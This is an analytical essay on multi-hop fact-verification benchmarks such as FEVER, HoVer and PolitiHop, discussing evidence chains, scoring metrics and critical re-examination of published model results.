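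*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) describes the organisers' own baseline attack, which uses 65 rules to reword or negate common types of claim rather than combining facts. One rule turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into a sentence that begins "There is a movie". These changes cut the accuracy of six systems by 11 to 29 points. Because the evidence stays the same, the drops show how much the systems depended on familiar wording.

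In *DeSePtion*, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) tested whether models can combine evidence. They wrote 1,000 claims and classed 417 as having multiple propositions, 313 as temporal and 270 as lexical variations. The multiple-proposition claims appear to be conjunctions and multi-hop claims.

Software created the conjunctions by joining two FEVER claims about the same subject, as in "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author." The new claim is supported if both halves are, and refuted if either half is. None of the conjunctions in the set are supported, so a system never has to confirm both halves, and one that had learned to associate the word "and" with unsupported claims would do well.

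The multi-hop claims are closer to evidence chains. The researchers took a claim with evidence on one page, chose another entity mentioned on that page, and added a description of it that a system can check only on the entity's own page. For example, they extended the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy by adding that its director was "a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". The claim doesn't name the director, Shane Black, so a system has to identify him before it can check the description.

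Checking some of the temporal claims also requires comparing facts from two pages. For example, to check that Indiana became a state within the lifetime of the Indiana Territory's first governor, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison and compare the year of his death, 1841, with the year of statehood, 1816.

The competition report gives average results for eight systems on the claims that passed the organisers' checks. The last row is from another team, whose claims required chains of comparisons between the sizes of regions.

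| Type of claim | Number | Right verdict | Right verdict and complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 50 | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Multi-hop | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Sizes of regions | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |

Even the 31.5% for multi-hop claims overstates performance, because some of these claims have the label "not enough information" and need no evidence. On Hidey and colleagues' own multi-hop claims, the systems failed on 50% of those with that label, but on 88% of the supported ones and 93% of the refuted ones.

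The search for evidence probably caused much of this failure. An earlier system by two of the same researchers found all the evidence for 86% of the FEVER claims that need one sentence, 17% of those that need two and 3% of those that need more.

But better search did not fix the problem. Hidey and colleagues built a system that chooses pages and sentences in sequence, so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones. On their multi-hop development claims, it found the complete evidence 45% of the time, compared with 29% for their previous system. However, only 34% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 56% for the previous system. They suspected that the model was learning a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. If so, some of the previous system's correct verdicts may not have depended on the evidence.

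The new system failed on the temporal claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. It retrieved both pages it needed, one on the tournament and one on the player, Bobby Orr, but could not then compare his birth year, 1948, with the year of the first tournament, 1976.

The results by type of claim reveal much more about combining evidence than the overall ranking does. Papelo, which judges each sentence separately, had the highest resilience, at 37.3%. But breakers had to submit equal numbers of claims for each verdict, so a system that always answered "not enough information" would have scored about 33%, higher than NSMN's 30.5%. Since no system scored much above 33%, Papelo's first place doesn't show that single-sentence judgements were enough.

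### Answering from memory

Current language models can also judge FEVER's claims without the evidence by remembering the facts, since Wikipedia, the source of the claims, is a standard part of their training text. This works for some real-world claims too. On AVeriTeC, a benchmark of such claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% with no evidence, and Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, on 52.0%. The paper's own system, which searches the web, reached 76.4%. FEVER's claims are probably easier to judge from memory, because they are short statements about well-known subjects.

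Judging a claim without evidence can be an advantage in practical fact-checking. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) proposes skipping the search whenever a model is confident enough in what it knows. On a benchmark, though, a correct verdict is hard to interpret if the model may not have used the evidence.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this on FEVER and other datasets by deleting evidence. A model gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers remove those sentences and ask again, and repeat this for several rounds. Once the supporting sentences have gone, the model should switch to "not enough information". One of their measures is

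immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy before it)

where accuracy is always against the original label. If a model went from 90% to 30%, its sensitivity would be 0.67, and a model that relied wholly on a single cited sentence would score 1.

The models often kept their verdicts after the supporting evidence was removed. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3 cited an unrelated sentence once it no longer had the supporting one. Across FEVER, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama fell after the first removals, then levelled off well above zero. Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on memory than on the evidence.

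The deletions show that the verdicts often did not depend on the cited sentences, but memory is only one possible explanation. FEVER's annotators missed many usable sentences, so some support may survive the first removal, although repeated rounds should remove most of it. A model that based its verdict on a phrase in the claim, such as "did not", would also keep that verdict without the evidence. Ruling that out would require claims whose wording does not predict the verdict.

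Deng and colleagues' remedy resembles the symmetric set. They trained models on each claim twice, once with the full text and its usual verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed and the verdict changed to "not enough information". This made models more responsive to missing evidence than ordinary training did.

When evidence contradicts what a model remembers, the model sometimes follows the evidence and sometimes its memory. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven language models on real-world claims, first without evidence and then with it. When a model had been consistently wrong, correct evidence corrected its verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. When given false evidence about claims they had consistently judged correctly, DeepSeek-V3 kept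 the right verdict 72% of the time and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 only 30%.

Sun and colleagues count it as a success when false evidence doesn't change a model's verdict, which is reasonable for a tool meant for checking the news. Under FEVER's definition, this would be an error, because the verdict depends on what the evidence states. A model that always accepted the claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, regardless of the evidence, would do well on Sun and colleagues' test but get half of the symmetric test wrong.

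## What does a score measure once evidence chains are annotated?

A model can get a verdict right from the wording of a claim or from memory, so many benchmarks also score the evidence it returns. Their scoring methods differ, and the choice of method can change which system ranks highest.

### Scoring the verdict

*Label accuracy* is the share of claims with the right verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others. About three quarters of the claims in PolitiHop's test set are false, so a system that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 75%. Ostrowski and colleagues therefore also report *macro-F1*, which gives each verdict equal weight. For each verdict,

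precision = claims correctly given this verdict / all claims given this verdict

recall = claims correctly given this verdict / all claims that should have it

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A system that always answers "false" has an F1 of 0.857 for false claims and zero for true and half-true ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.286.

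### Scoring the evidence

The same measures work for evidence, with sentences in place of verdicts:

evidence precision = gold sentences returned / all sentences returned

evidence recall = gold sentences returned / all gold sentences for the claim

Evidence F1 combines precision and recall as before. *Exact match* is stricter because it is 1 only if the system returns exactly the gold sentences, and 0 otherwise.

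In sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, the competition's scoring software, a claim's recall is 1 if the system returned a complete evidence set and 0 if it didn't. The documentation gives an example with two claims that each need two sentences. The system returns only one of the sentences for one claim, and both plus an irrelevant one for the other. Average precision is 0.833 (the mean of 1 and 2/3), recall is 0.5 (ordinary recall would be 0.75) and F1 is 0.625.

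Evidence F1 depends heavily on how many sentences a system returns. In the 2018 FEVER competition, Thorne and colleagues report these results for three of the top four teams:

| System | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Right verdict | Right verdict and complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 42.3% | 70.9% | 53.0% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Athene | 23.6% | 85.2% | 37.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
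| Papelo | 92.2% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 57.4% |

Papelo had the best F1 because it returned hardly any irrelevant sentences, but it found complete evidence for only half the claims. Athene found complete evidence for 85% and did better on both measures that score the verdict.

*GEAR* (2019), which describes another FEVER system, shows that evidence F1 can change greatly while verdict accuracy stays the same. Dropping sentences that scored below a threshold doubled F1, from 37.7% to 75.7%, but accuracy stayed at 74.8%. The dropped sentences were mostly irrelevant and had evidently done little to reduce accuracy.

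### Joint scores

The *FEVER score* requires both parts of the answer. Let *y* be the right verdict, *ŷ* the system's verdict and *R* the sentences it returned. For each supported or refuted claim,

FEVER score = 1 if *ŷ* = *y* and *R* contains every sentence of at least one evidence set; otherwise 0

A claim labelled "not enough information" needs only the right verdict. A system's FEVER score is the average over all claims. Only the first five sentences a system returns as evidence count, and the software ignores the rest without penalty. Without this cap, a system could return whole pages and be almost sure to include the required evidence.

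Aly and colleagues use the same rule for FEVEROUS, with a cap of five sentences and 25 table cells. They left precision out of the score because the annotators are unlikely to have found all the valid evidence. Unlike FEVER, FEVEROUS also includes evidence for "not enough information" claims, which consists of the most relevant facts the annotator could find. A system therefore can't score on these claims without searching.

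Jiang and colleagues define the *HoVer score* by document:

HoVer score = 1 if *ŷ* = *y* and *R* contains at least one gold sentence from every supporting document; otherwise 0

This applies to every claim, whatever its verdict. According to the dataset's website (UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics, *What is HoVer?*), HoVer scores a claim with *k* supporting documents on the first *k* + 1 documents the system returns and the top two sentences from each. At most six sentences therefore count for a two-document claim, and ten for a four-document claim.

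Some joint scores are much more lenient. Deng and colleagues describe a "strict" accuracy that requires the right verdict and at least one gold sentence. This is the same as the FEVER score on claims that need only one sentence of evidence, but on claims that need a chain, it gives full credit for the right verdict with only part of the chain.

### One claim under every rule

The invented claim "Orla Venn grew up in a town whose cathedral was designed by a Dane" is supported by three sentences, and a checker needs all of them. One, on Venn's page, gives her home town as Tarrow. The other two are on Tarrow's page, where one names the cathedral's architect, Jens Holm, and the other describes Holm as Danish. System A returns the right verdict but only the sentence from Venn's page. System B returns the right verdict and exactly the three sentences needed. System C returns the wrong verdict with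 exactly the same three sentences.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence recall, by sentence | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence F1, by sentence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence recall and F1, FEVER software | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict and one gold sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FEVER score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
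| HoVer score | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Macro-F1 is missing because it is computed over a whole set of claims. A and B have the same label accuracy, and B and C score the same on the evidence measures. The FEVER and HoVer scores separate B, the only system that got everything right, from both A and C.

The FEVER and HoVer scores agree here, but they can differ. If system A had also returned the sentence that names Holm, it would have a gold sentence from each page. Its HoVer score would then be 1, although nothing it returned gives Holm's nationality, and its FEVER score would still be 0. If system B had added two irrelevant sentences, its precision would fall to 0.6 and its exact match to 0, but neither joint score would change.

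### Why longer chains score lower

Suppose a system finds each sentence it needs with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and always gives the right verdict when it has the evidence. If a claim needs all *n* sentences, the system finds them all with probability 0.8ⁿ. If any one of the *n* sentences is enough, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ.

| Marked sentences | All needed | Any one sufficient |
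|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | 41% | 99.8% |

For supported and refuted claims, these are also the system's FEVER scores. With three marked sentences, the same system would score 51% if the sentences form a chain and 99% if they are alternatives. This difference affects comparisons between FEVER, where most marked sentences are alternatives, and HoVer, where they usually aren't.

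In a real search, finding one sentence is not independent of finding another. If the system can find the second sentence only after reading the first, and then finds it 80% of the time, the figures for complete chains are the same. They would fall more slowly as chains get longer if the sentences tended to turn up together, as two from one page might, and faster if the later ones were harder to find.

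Ostrowski and colleagues found that FEVER scores were lower on PolitiHop claims with larger evidence sets. We would expect this even from a model that reasoned equally well about all the claims, so a falling joint score is not by itself evidence of weak reasoning.

Verdict accuracy on claims where the system found a complete evidence set is more informative than the joint score. Two systems could both have a joint score of 41% on four-sentence claims even if only one of them has a problem with judgement. The first might find complete evidence for 41% of the claims and judge all of those correctly, while the second finds it for 82% and gets half of those wrong.

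*GEAR* reports a related figure, the *oracle FEVER score*, which is what a system would score if its last stage were perfect. GEAR's score was 91.1% before it dropped any sentences. This is higher than the share of supported and refuted claims for which it found complete evidence (86.7%), because a perfect last stage would also get every "not enough information" claim right.

### Supplying the gold evidence

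Researchers can also test judgement directly by skipping the search and giving the model the gold evidence. If the annotation is complete, any remaining errors can't come from missing evidence. The difference from the model's ordinary accuracy is then roughly the accuracy lost to imperfect search. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised the tested language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

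A high score with gold evidence needs to be compared with a claim-only score. On HoVer, BERT got 81.2% of verdicts right with the gold evidence and 63.7% with the claim alone, so the evidence added only 17.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from a single evidence sentence rather than the full chain.

The test is also easier than the real task, because someone has already removed the irrelevant sentences. When Thorne and colleagues gave their best verdict model the complete gold pages instead of the gold sentences, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 63.7%, even though the pages contained all the evidence. So part of what looks like a search problem may be difficulty judging claims when irrelevant text is present.

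FEVER has no gold evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues had to substitute other sentences for this test. They trained one version of the model with sentences from the page that best matched each of these claims, and another with random sentences from Wikipedia. The random version scored higher on the gold-evidence test, at 88.0%, presumably because an unrelated sentence is easy to recognise. But it did worse in the full system, with a joint score of 23.5% compared with 32.6%, so choosing between the two by their gold-evidence scores would have meant picking the wrong one.

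FEVEROUS avoids the need to invent evidence. On this dataset, a RoBERTa model given gold evidence had an F1 of 0.89 for supported claims and 0.87 for refuted ones, but only 0.34 for "not enough information". Only 3% of the training claims have that label, so the low score may be partly due to too few training examples.

Gold evidence can also help to locate errors without changing the model's input. Pavlíček and colleagues traced it through their system from the search to the final verdict. In a test where the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 supported or refuted claims. The model had the complete gold evidence for 33 of them, so more searching would not have helped with those. The model itself answered "not enough information" on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's automatic checks then overturned.

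### Lucky verdicts

Requiring evidence catches some verdicts that are right by luck. Of the 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues checked by hand, 28.5% were correct verdicts that lacked the required evidence. Some of these verdicts were probably not lucky, because in 21.9% of the 961 errors the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

But a joint score cannot show that the verdict *depended* on the evidence. Imagine a system that uses GEAR's search to return sentences and a claim-only model to choose the verdict, with no connection between the two. If that model has BERT's claim-only accuracy of 61.7% for each verdict, whether or not the search succeeds, the system's FEVER score would be

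61.7% × (1/3 + 2/3 × 86.7%) = 56.2%

That score would have placed fifth in the 2018 competition, just behind Papelo, even though the system never compares a claim with its evidence. Longer chains make such lucky results less likely, because the search has to find more sentences, but they do not rule them out.

These scores also usually ignore order. Ostrowski and colleagues point out that their measures don't account for the order of the sentences and that their models don't predict it. In the Orla Venn example, a system might return the sentence about Venn's childhood but never use it, and find Holm by searching for Danish architects instead. It would get the same score as a system that followed the chain from Venn to Tarrow to Holm. FEVEROUS includes a log of each annotator's searches and clicks, which could help reconstruct the annotator's route, but its score doesn't use the log.

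### Evidence the annotators missed

A system also loses credit under a joint score if it returns good evidence that nobody annotated. This is likely to happen often, because people choose different evidence even when they agree about the claim. In FEVEROUS, pairs of annotators marked identical evidence for only 42% of claims. In 27%, one annotator's evidence was a subset of the other's, so someone had probably marked more than necessary. When the evidence was identical, agreement on the verdict was 0.92, compared with 0.65 overall. Most of the disagreement about verdicts therefore came from annotators using different evidence.

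Missing annotations affect training as well as scoring. NSMN learned to select evidence by treating the sentences marked as evidence as correct and all others as incorrect. But FEVER's annotators missed many relevant sentences, so some of the sentences treated as incorrect were good evidence. To reduce this problem in their own training data, Deng and colleagues used three language models to find further evidence and added the sentences that most of the models chose.

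Adding sentences is harder when there are several ways to check a claim. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Dr. Fauci advised against wearing masks outdoors in a recent press statement. One could refute it by showing that someone else made the statement or that the statement's content was wrong. The two refutations may share no evidence, and an annotator who has found one has little reason to look for the other.

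*Beyond Verdicts* (2026), on scientific claims, deals with this by scoring the explanation separately from the verdict. It compares a model's reasoning with that of human experts, but also recognises a different route if the evidence supports it and it is sufficient. Akhtar and colleagues instead propose an automatic score:

Ev2R = 0.5 × evidence F1 + 0.5 × *p*

Here a language model calculates evidence F1 by breaking the returned and gold evidence into individual facts and checking which facts in each support the other. The second term, *p*, is the probability that a separate model gives the right verdict when it sees only the claim and the returned evidence. This term gives some credit to evidence that the annotators did not mark. For example, one claim is that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of remittances. The gold evidence ranks it seventh, while one system's evidence ranks it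 sixth. F1 is low because the two disagree, but both refute the claim.

On real-world claims, Ev2R scores correlated at 0.50 with human ratings of whether the returned evidence led to the same verdict as the gold evidence. METEOR, which measures similarity of wording, correlated at 0.15. On FEVER, Ev2R's correlation was 0.37, lower than the 0.46 achieved by asking GPT-4o to judge the evidence without any gold evidence. Half of the Ev2R score depends on a model's verdict, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that such models can rely on overlapping words, so evidence that repeats the claim's wording could get credit even if a link in the chain is missing.

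## What did PolitiHop find when real political claims were annotated with linked evidence?

Real political claims usually needed more evidence than FEVER's. Ostrowski and colleagues annotated 500 political claims for PolitiHop, and 24.8% needed only one sentence of evidence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. In their experiments, a network that passes information between sentences had no clear advantage over one that judges each sentence separately, so the results don't establish that a model has to connect the sentences to do well.

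### How the annotators chose the evidence

The claims come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation whose journalists publish an article on each claim they check. PolitiHop gives a model the claim, the speaker's name and the article, which has 28 sentences on average. The model has to pick out the evidence sentences and label the claim true, half-true or false. The evidence is always in the article, so the model doesn't have to search an encyclopedia.

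Annotators read the claim and the article, picked the evidence and then chose a verdict. Each sentence in an evidence set had to follow from the one before, and the whole set had to be enough to verify the claim and explain the verdict. If the article gave several independent reasons for the verdict, each could have its own set. Annotators also checked whether the article's sources contained the same evidence, but they collected too little data on this to analyse. Ostrowski and colleagues dropped a fourth label, "not enough evidence", because annotators rarely used it and often disagreed about it.

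| | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 200 |
| Annotators per claim | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence sets per article | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Sentences per set | 2.59 | 2.88 |
| Evidence sentences per article | 6.33 | 11.75 |
| False, half-true, true | 216, 47, 37 | 149, 30, 21 |

The test articles have more evidence sets mainly because the table includes both annotators' sets, so the figure of 11.75 sentences per article probably includes many sentences twice. When the best model returned six sentences per article, 54.5% of them were gold evidence, and those gold sentences made up 47.2% of all the gold evidence. These percentages imply about seven different gold sentences per article.

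For training, Ostrowski and colleagues turned each evidence set into a separate example, so the 300 claims became 733 examples. They kept 141 of these as a development set. Each development example therefore has only one correct evidence set, while a test claim has about four.

On the test claims, the two annotators' agreement on the verdict had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.638, slightly below FEVER's 0.684 on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale. Their agreement on which sentences were evidence was only 0.437, and it was lower for longer articles. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since two people can choose different evidence sets that are both sufficient, but it still limits how high any model can score on evidence. The annotators' own evidence F1, apparently from comparing one with the other, was 52.4%.

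### One claim, two refutations

In February 2020, a viral post claimed that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after it emerged that the coronavirus does not affect Muslims. PolitiFact (2020) rated the post "Pants on Fire", and its PolitiHop label is "false". PolitiFact's article makes two separate arguments against the claim, and PolitiHop has an evidence set for each.

One argument is about the dates of the video that came with the claim. The footage was on Facebook by 26 May 2019, and a YouTube post of 7 November 2019 placed the conversions in the Philippines. According to the next sentence, both posts are older than the first report of the outbreak, on 31 December 2019. The footage therefore can't show people converting because of the virus. These sentences form a chain because a reader needs the earlier ones to know which posts "both posts" refers to in the last one.

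The other argument is about immunity. The article states that Muslims can catch the virus, and adds that Iran had become the second centre of the outbreak. To see why Iran is relevant, a reader has to know that most Iranians are Muslim.

Either argument is enough to reach the verdict, and neither needs all of its sentences. Without the YouTube sentence, the dates of the Facebook post and the outbreak still show that the footage is too old. In the immunity argument, the sentence that Muslims are not immune contradicts the claim by itself, and the fact about Iran only backs it up. A model that reads one sentence at a time could therefore get this claim right.

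### A model that reads sentences separately

BERT, the single-inference-step model that Ostrowski and colleagues used, represents each sentence *s*, together with the claim and the speaker's name, as a vector *h*(*s*). Three equations turn these vectors into a verdict:

p(*v* | *s*) = softmax(Linear₁(*h*(*s*)))

w(*s*) = softmax(Linear₂(*h*(*s*)))

p(*v*) = sum over all sentences of w(*s*) × p(*v* | *s*)

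Each "Linear" is a layer that computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, with weights learned in training. Softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to one. The first equation gives the probability of each verdict *v* based on sentence *s* alone. The second gives the importance of the sentence relative to the others, and the third averages the verdict probabilities across sentences, weighted by importance. The model returns the six most important sentences as its evidence, because one annotator marked about six per article.

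Suppose the model gives the sentence on the Facebook post a weight of 0.1 and a 0.4 probability of "false", the sentence comparing the dates a weight of 0.3 and a probability of 0.7, and the sentence on immunity a weight of 0.6 and a probability of 0.95. The overall probability of "false" is then 0.04 + 0.21 + 0.57 = 0.82, most of which comes from the immunity sentence. The model never uses the Facebook date to interpret the sentence about "both posts".

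### A model that lets sentences exchange information

Their other model was a network from Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-XH*, which adds a step before those three equations. BERT already uses attention, a method for updating the vector of each word with information from the other words in the same text. Transformer-XH also applies attention between texts. Each sentence has a marker at its start whose vector represents the whole sentence, and the network updates it with information from the markers of the other sentences:

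*g*(*s*) = sum over linked sentences *t* of softmax(*q*(*s*) · *k*(*t*) / √*d*) × *u*(*t*)

The network computes the vectors *q*, *k* and *u* from the markers, and *d* is their length. The product *q*(*s*) · *k*(*t*) determines how much of *u*(*t*) is passed from sentence *t* to sentence *s*. Another linear layer then combines *g*(*s*) with the vector for *s*. In the coronavirus example, the vector for the sentence about "both posts" could then include the dates of the posts.

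Ostrowski and colleagues call each of these layers a hop. They linked every sentence in the article to every other, so one layer can pass information between any two sentences. Further layers let the network pass on information it has already combined.

Earlier results gave good reason to expect the exchange to help. On HotpotQA questions that lead from one page to another, Zhao and colleagues found that Transformer-XH gave exactly the right answer 52.4% of the time, against 31.3% for a BERT model that read each document separately. On FEVER claims with several pieces of evidence, its joint score was 58.5%, against 39.2% for Liu and colleagues' network. Both systems used the same retrieved sentences, so the difference came from their verdicts.

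Part of Transformer-XH's gain on FEVER may have come from giving definite verdicts more often. If the results for both networks cover the same groups of claims, their overall accuracy implies that Transformer-XH correctly labeled about 69% of the "not enough information" claims, compared with about 78% for Liu and colleagues' network. Transformer-XH also scored slightly lower over the whole test set.

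### Results on full articles

Ostrowski and colleagues trained each model on PolitiHop alone, on LIAR-PLUS alone, and on LIAR-PLUS followed by PolitiHop. LIAR-PLUS extends LIAR, a collection of 12,800 PolitiFact claims, with summaries extracted automatically from the PolitiFact articles. The summaries explain the verdict, but nobody marked which sentences in the article lead to the verdict, how those sentences are linked, or whether there are alternative sets of evidence. In these experiments, each LIAR-PLUS claim has a single evidence set.

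These are the results on PolitiHop's 200 test claims:

| Training data | Model | Right verdict | Verdict macro-F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always "false" | 75.0% | 28.6% | – | – |
| LIAR-PLUS | BERT | 76.0% | 57.0% | 32.9% | 13.0% |
| LIAR-PLUS | Transformer-XH | 79.5% | 56.3% | 30.3% | 12.0% |
| PolitiHop | BERT | 76.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 24.5% |
| PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 75.5% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
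| Both | BERT | 79.5% | 57.8% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
| Both | Transformer-XH | 80.5% | 57.3% | 47.2% | 24.5% |

The best accuracy, 80.5%, is only 5.5 points above always answering "false", a difference of 11 claims out of 200. With so few claims, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about 5.5 points in either direction. The macro-F1 scores are clearer evidence that the models learned something about the less common verdicts, but the best score in the table is far below the annotators' 76.3%.

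In PolitiHop's test results, BERT had a higher macro-F1 than Transformer-XH with all three kinds of training, and a higher evidence F1 and joint score with two of the three. Transformer-XH had the higher joint score only after training on both datasets, by a margin of two claims. Its lead was much larger on the development set, at 38.3% to 28.4%, but Ostrowski and colleagues also used that set to choose which version of each model to keep. The test results therefore don't support their conclusion that Transformer-XH slightly outperforms BERT in most settings, especially at finding evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that neither model clearly outperforms the other on full articles.

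The researchers also trained each model only once, with a single random seed. The seed fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples, and with only 592 examples, a different seed can easily change the results by a few points. A gap of one or two claims between models is therefore no evidence that one design is better than another.

The training data had larger effects. Adding LIAR-PLUS to PolitiHop raised macro-F1 by 13 or 14 points, and adding PolitiHop to LIAR-PLUS roughly doubled the joint score. The models seem to have learned to judge claims mainly from the larger dataset and to pick out evidence from the annotated sets.

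Training Transformer-XH to find evidence did not noticeably improve its verdicts. In another experiment, Ostrowski and colleagues trained it on both datasets using only the verdict labels. The joint score fell from 24.5% to 13.0% and evidence F1 from 47.2% to 32.4%, but accuracy rose to 81.5%, with two more claims classified correctly. If the model had reached its verdicts mainly through the annotated evidence, we would expect accuracy to fall as well.

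The paper's main table also swaps the development and test results of a baseline that chooses sentences and verdicts at random, which makes the task look harder than it is. The table gives the baseline a test accuracy of 27.7%, which is impossible with 200 claims because each is worth half a percentage point. An appendix table lists the two sets of results the other way round, and those figures fit the number of claims. The baseline's joint score on the test set is therefore 4.5%, not 0.7%, and about 30% of the sentences it picks are gold evidence.

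### Did more exchange between sentences help?

If the claims need long chains of inference, several layers of exchange should work better than one. Ostrowski and colleagues tested one to seven layers on shortened articles that had no more non-evidence sentences than evidence sentences.

| Layers | Right verdict, development | Joint score, development | Right verdict, test | Joint score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
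| 1 | 75.2% | 52.5% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 53.9% | 78.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 50.4% | 82.0% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 51.8% | 76.5% | 32.0% |
| 6 | 73.0% | 50.4% | 81.5% | 35.0% |
| 7 | 71.6% | 50.4% | 81.5% | 33.0% |

Performance follows no pattern as the number of layers changes. One layer has the best accuracy on the development set and ties for the second-best joint score on the test set. The best joint score comes with two layers on one set and six on the other, from which Ostrowski and colleagues infer that a model should learn how many layers each claim needs. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the highest and lowest test scores differ by only eight claims. In their conclusion, they also cite the benefit of more than one layer as evidence that the task is multi-hop, although they had found no clear pattern in these results.

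If exchanging information between sentences helps a model combine evidence, Transformer-XH should gain most over BERT on larger evidence sets. On a version of the development set with altered distractors, it gained most on the smaller ones. For sets of one or two sentences, its joint score was 74.4%, compared with 62.2% for BERT. For sets of three or more, the scores were 42.4% and 40.7%, a difference of one example, and both models got 66.1% of the verdicts right. With 141 examples, this pattern could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that Transformer-XH was better at combining evidence.

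Ostrowski and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights. In the last layer, links from evidence sentences had about 8% more weight than average, and links from other sentences had about 4% less. The difference is statistically very clear but small, and they regard it as a limitation of the model.

On full articles, the best test accuracy and joint score came from giving the models each sentence's position in the article. This raised Transformer-XH's accuracy from 80.5% to 84.0% and its joint score from 24.5% to 26.5%, but BERT did not improve. The gain may not be real, because on the development set accuracy fell slightly and the joint score stayed the same. If it is real, Transformer-XH may have used the order of the journalist's argument, or it may have learned that sentences in certain parts of a PolitiFact article tend to reveal the verdict.

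### Training on FEVER first

FEVER has hundreds of times as many claims as PolitiHop, so training on it first might teach a model skills it could use on political claims. Ostrowski and colleagues trained Transformer-XH on FEVER, then LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop. They report that the model could not use any reasoning skills from FEVER.

Training on FEVER first gave mixed results on the test set. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.0% and macro-F1 from 57.3% to 59.9%, but evidence F1 fell from 47.2% to 45.1% and the joint score from 24.5% to 21.5%. The accuracy gain amounts to five claims and the joint score drop to six. On the development set, every measure fell, with macro-F1 down 16 points. The experiment gives no good reason to train on FEVER first, but it can't show whether any reasoning skills carried over.

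Several differences between FEVER and PolitiHop may explain the lack of a clear benefit. Ostrowski and colleagues compared word frequencies across datasets using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.278 between FEVER and PolitiHop, but only 0.063 between LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. PolitiHop also has several times as many input sentences per claim as FEVER, and it uses the label "half-true" where FEVER uses "not enough information".

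### Distractors that share a name

A model might choose evidence by matching names instead of following the argument. To test this, Ostrowski and colleagues took the shortened articles and replaced each non-evidence sentence with one from any PolitiFact article that shared at least one name with the evidence. A sentence about the same politician but a different controversy could then look relevant when it wasn't.

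| Distractors (test set) | Right verdict | Verdict macro-F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same article | 82.0% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| From any article, with a shared name | 77.0% | 56.4% | 63.6% | 33.5% |

The PolitiHop paper concludes that Transformer-XH is robust to overlapping names. However, replacing the distractors changed their topic as well as the names in them. A sentence from the same article is usually about the same events as the evidence, and even a person can find it hard to decide whether it counts as evidence. A sentence from another article is probably easier to rule out, even if it shares a name with the evidence. This would explain why evidence F1 went up in a test that was supposed to be harder.

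Accuracy fell even though the evidence sentences were the same in both versions, so the model's verdict depended on more than the gold evidence. The unmarked sentences in the original article may have helped the model reach the verdict, either as background or because they contain evidence that the annotators left out. Unrelated sentences may also have misled the model.

Ostrowski and colleagues also compared development examples with more and less overlap in names. When evidence and other sentences shared at least 40% of the names, Transformer-XH had an evidence F1 of 48.5% and an accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 59.1% and 77.0% when they shared fewer. BERT's accuracy fell further, from 75.4% to 66.7%. This is some evidence that shared names affect Transformer-XH less than BERT, but the lower scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which states that overlap did not harm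 either evidence retrieval or verdicts.

### Are all the sentences in a set necessary?

The 24.8% figure is the main evidence that PolitiHop's claims need more reasoning than FEVER's. But FEVER's annotators had to keep the evidence as short as possible, whereas PolitiHop's had to choose sentences that sum up the whole article and provide as much evidence as possible. Given the same article, PolitiHop's annotators would probably have marked more sentences than FEVER's even if one was enough, as in the immunity argument.

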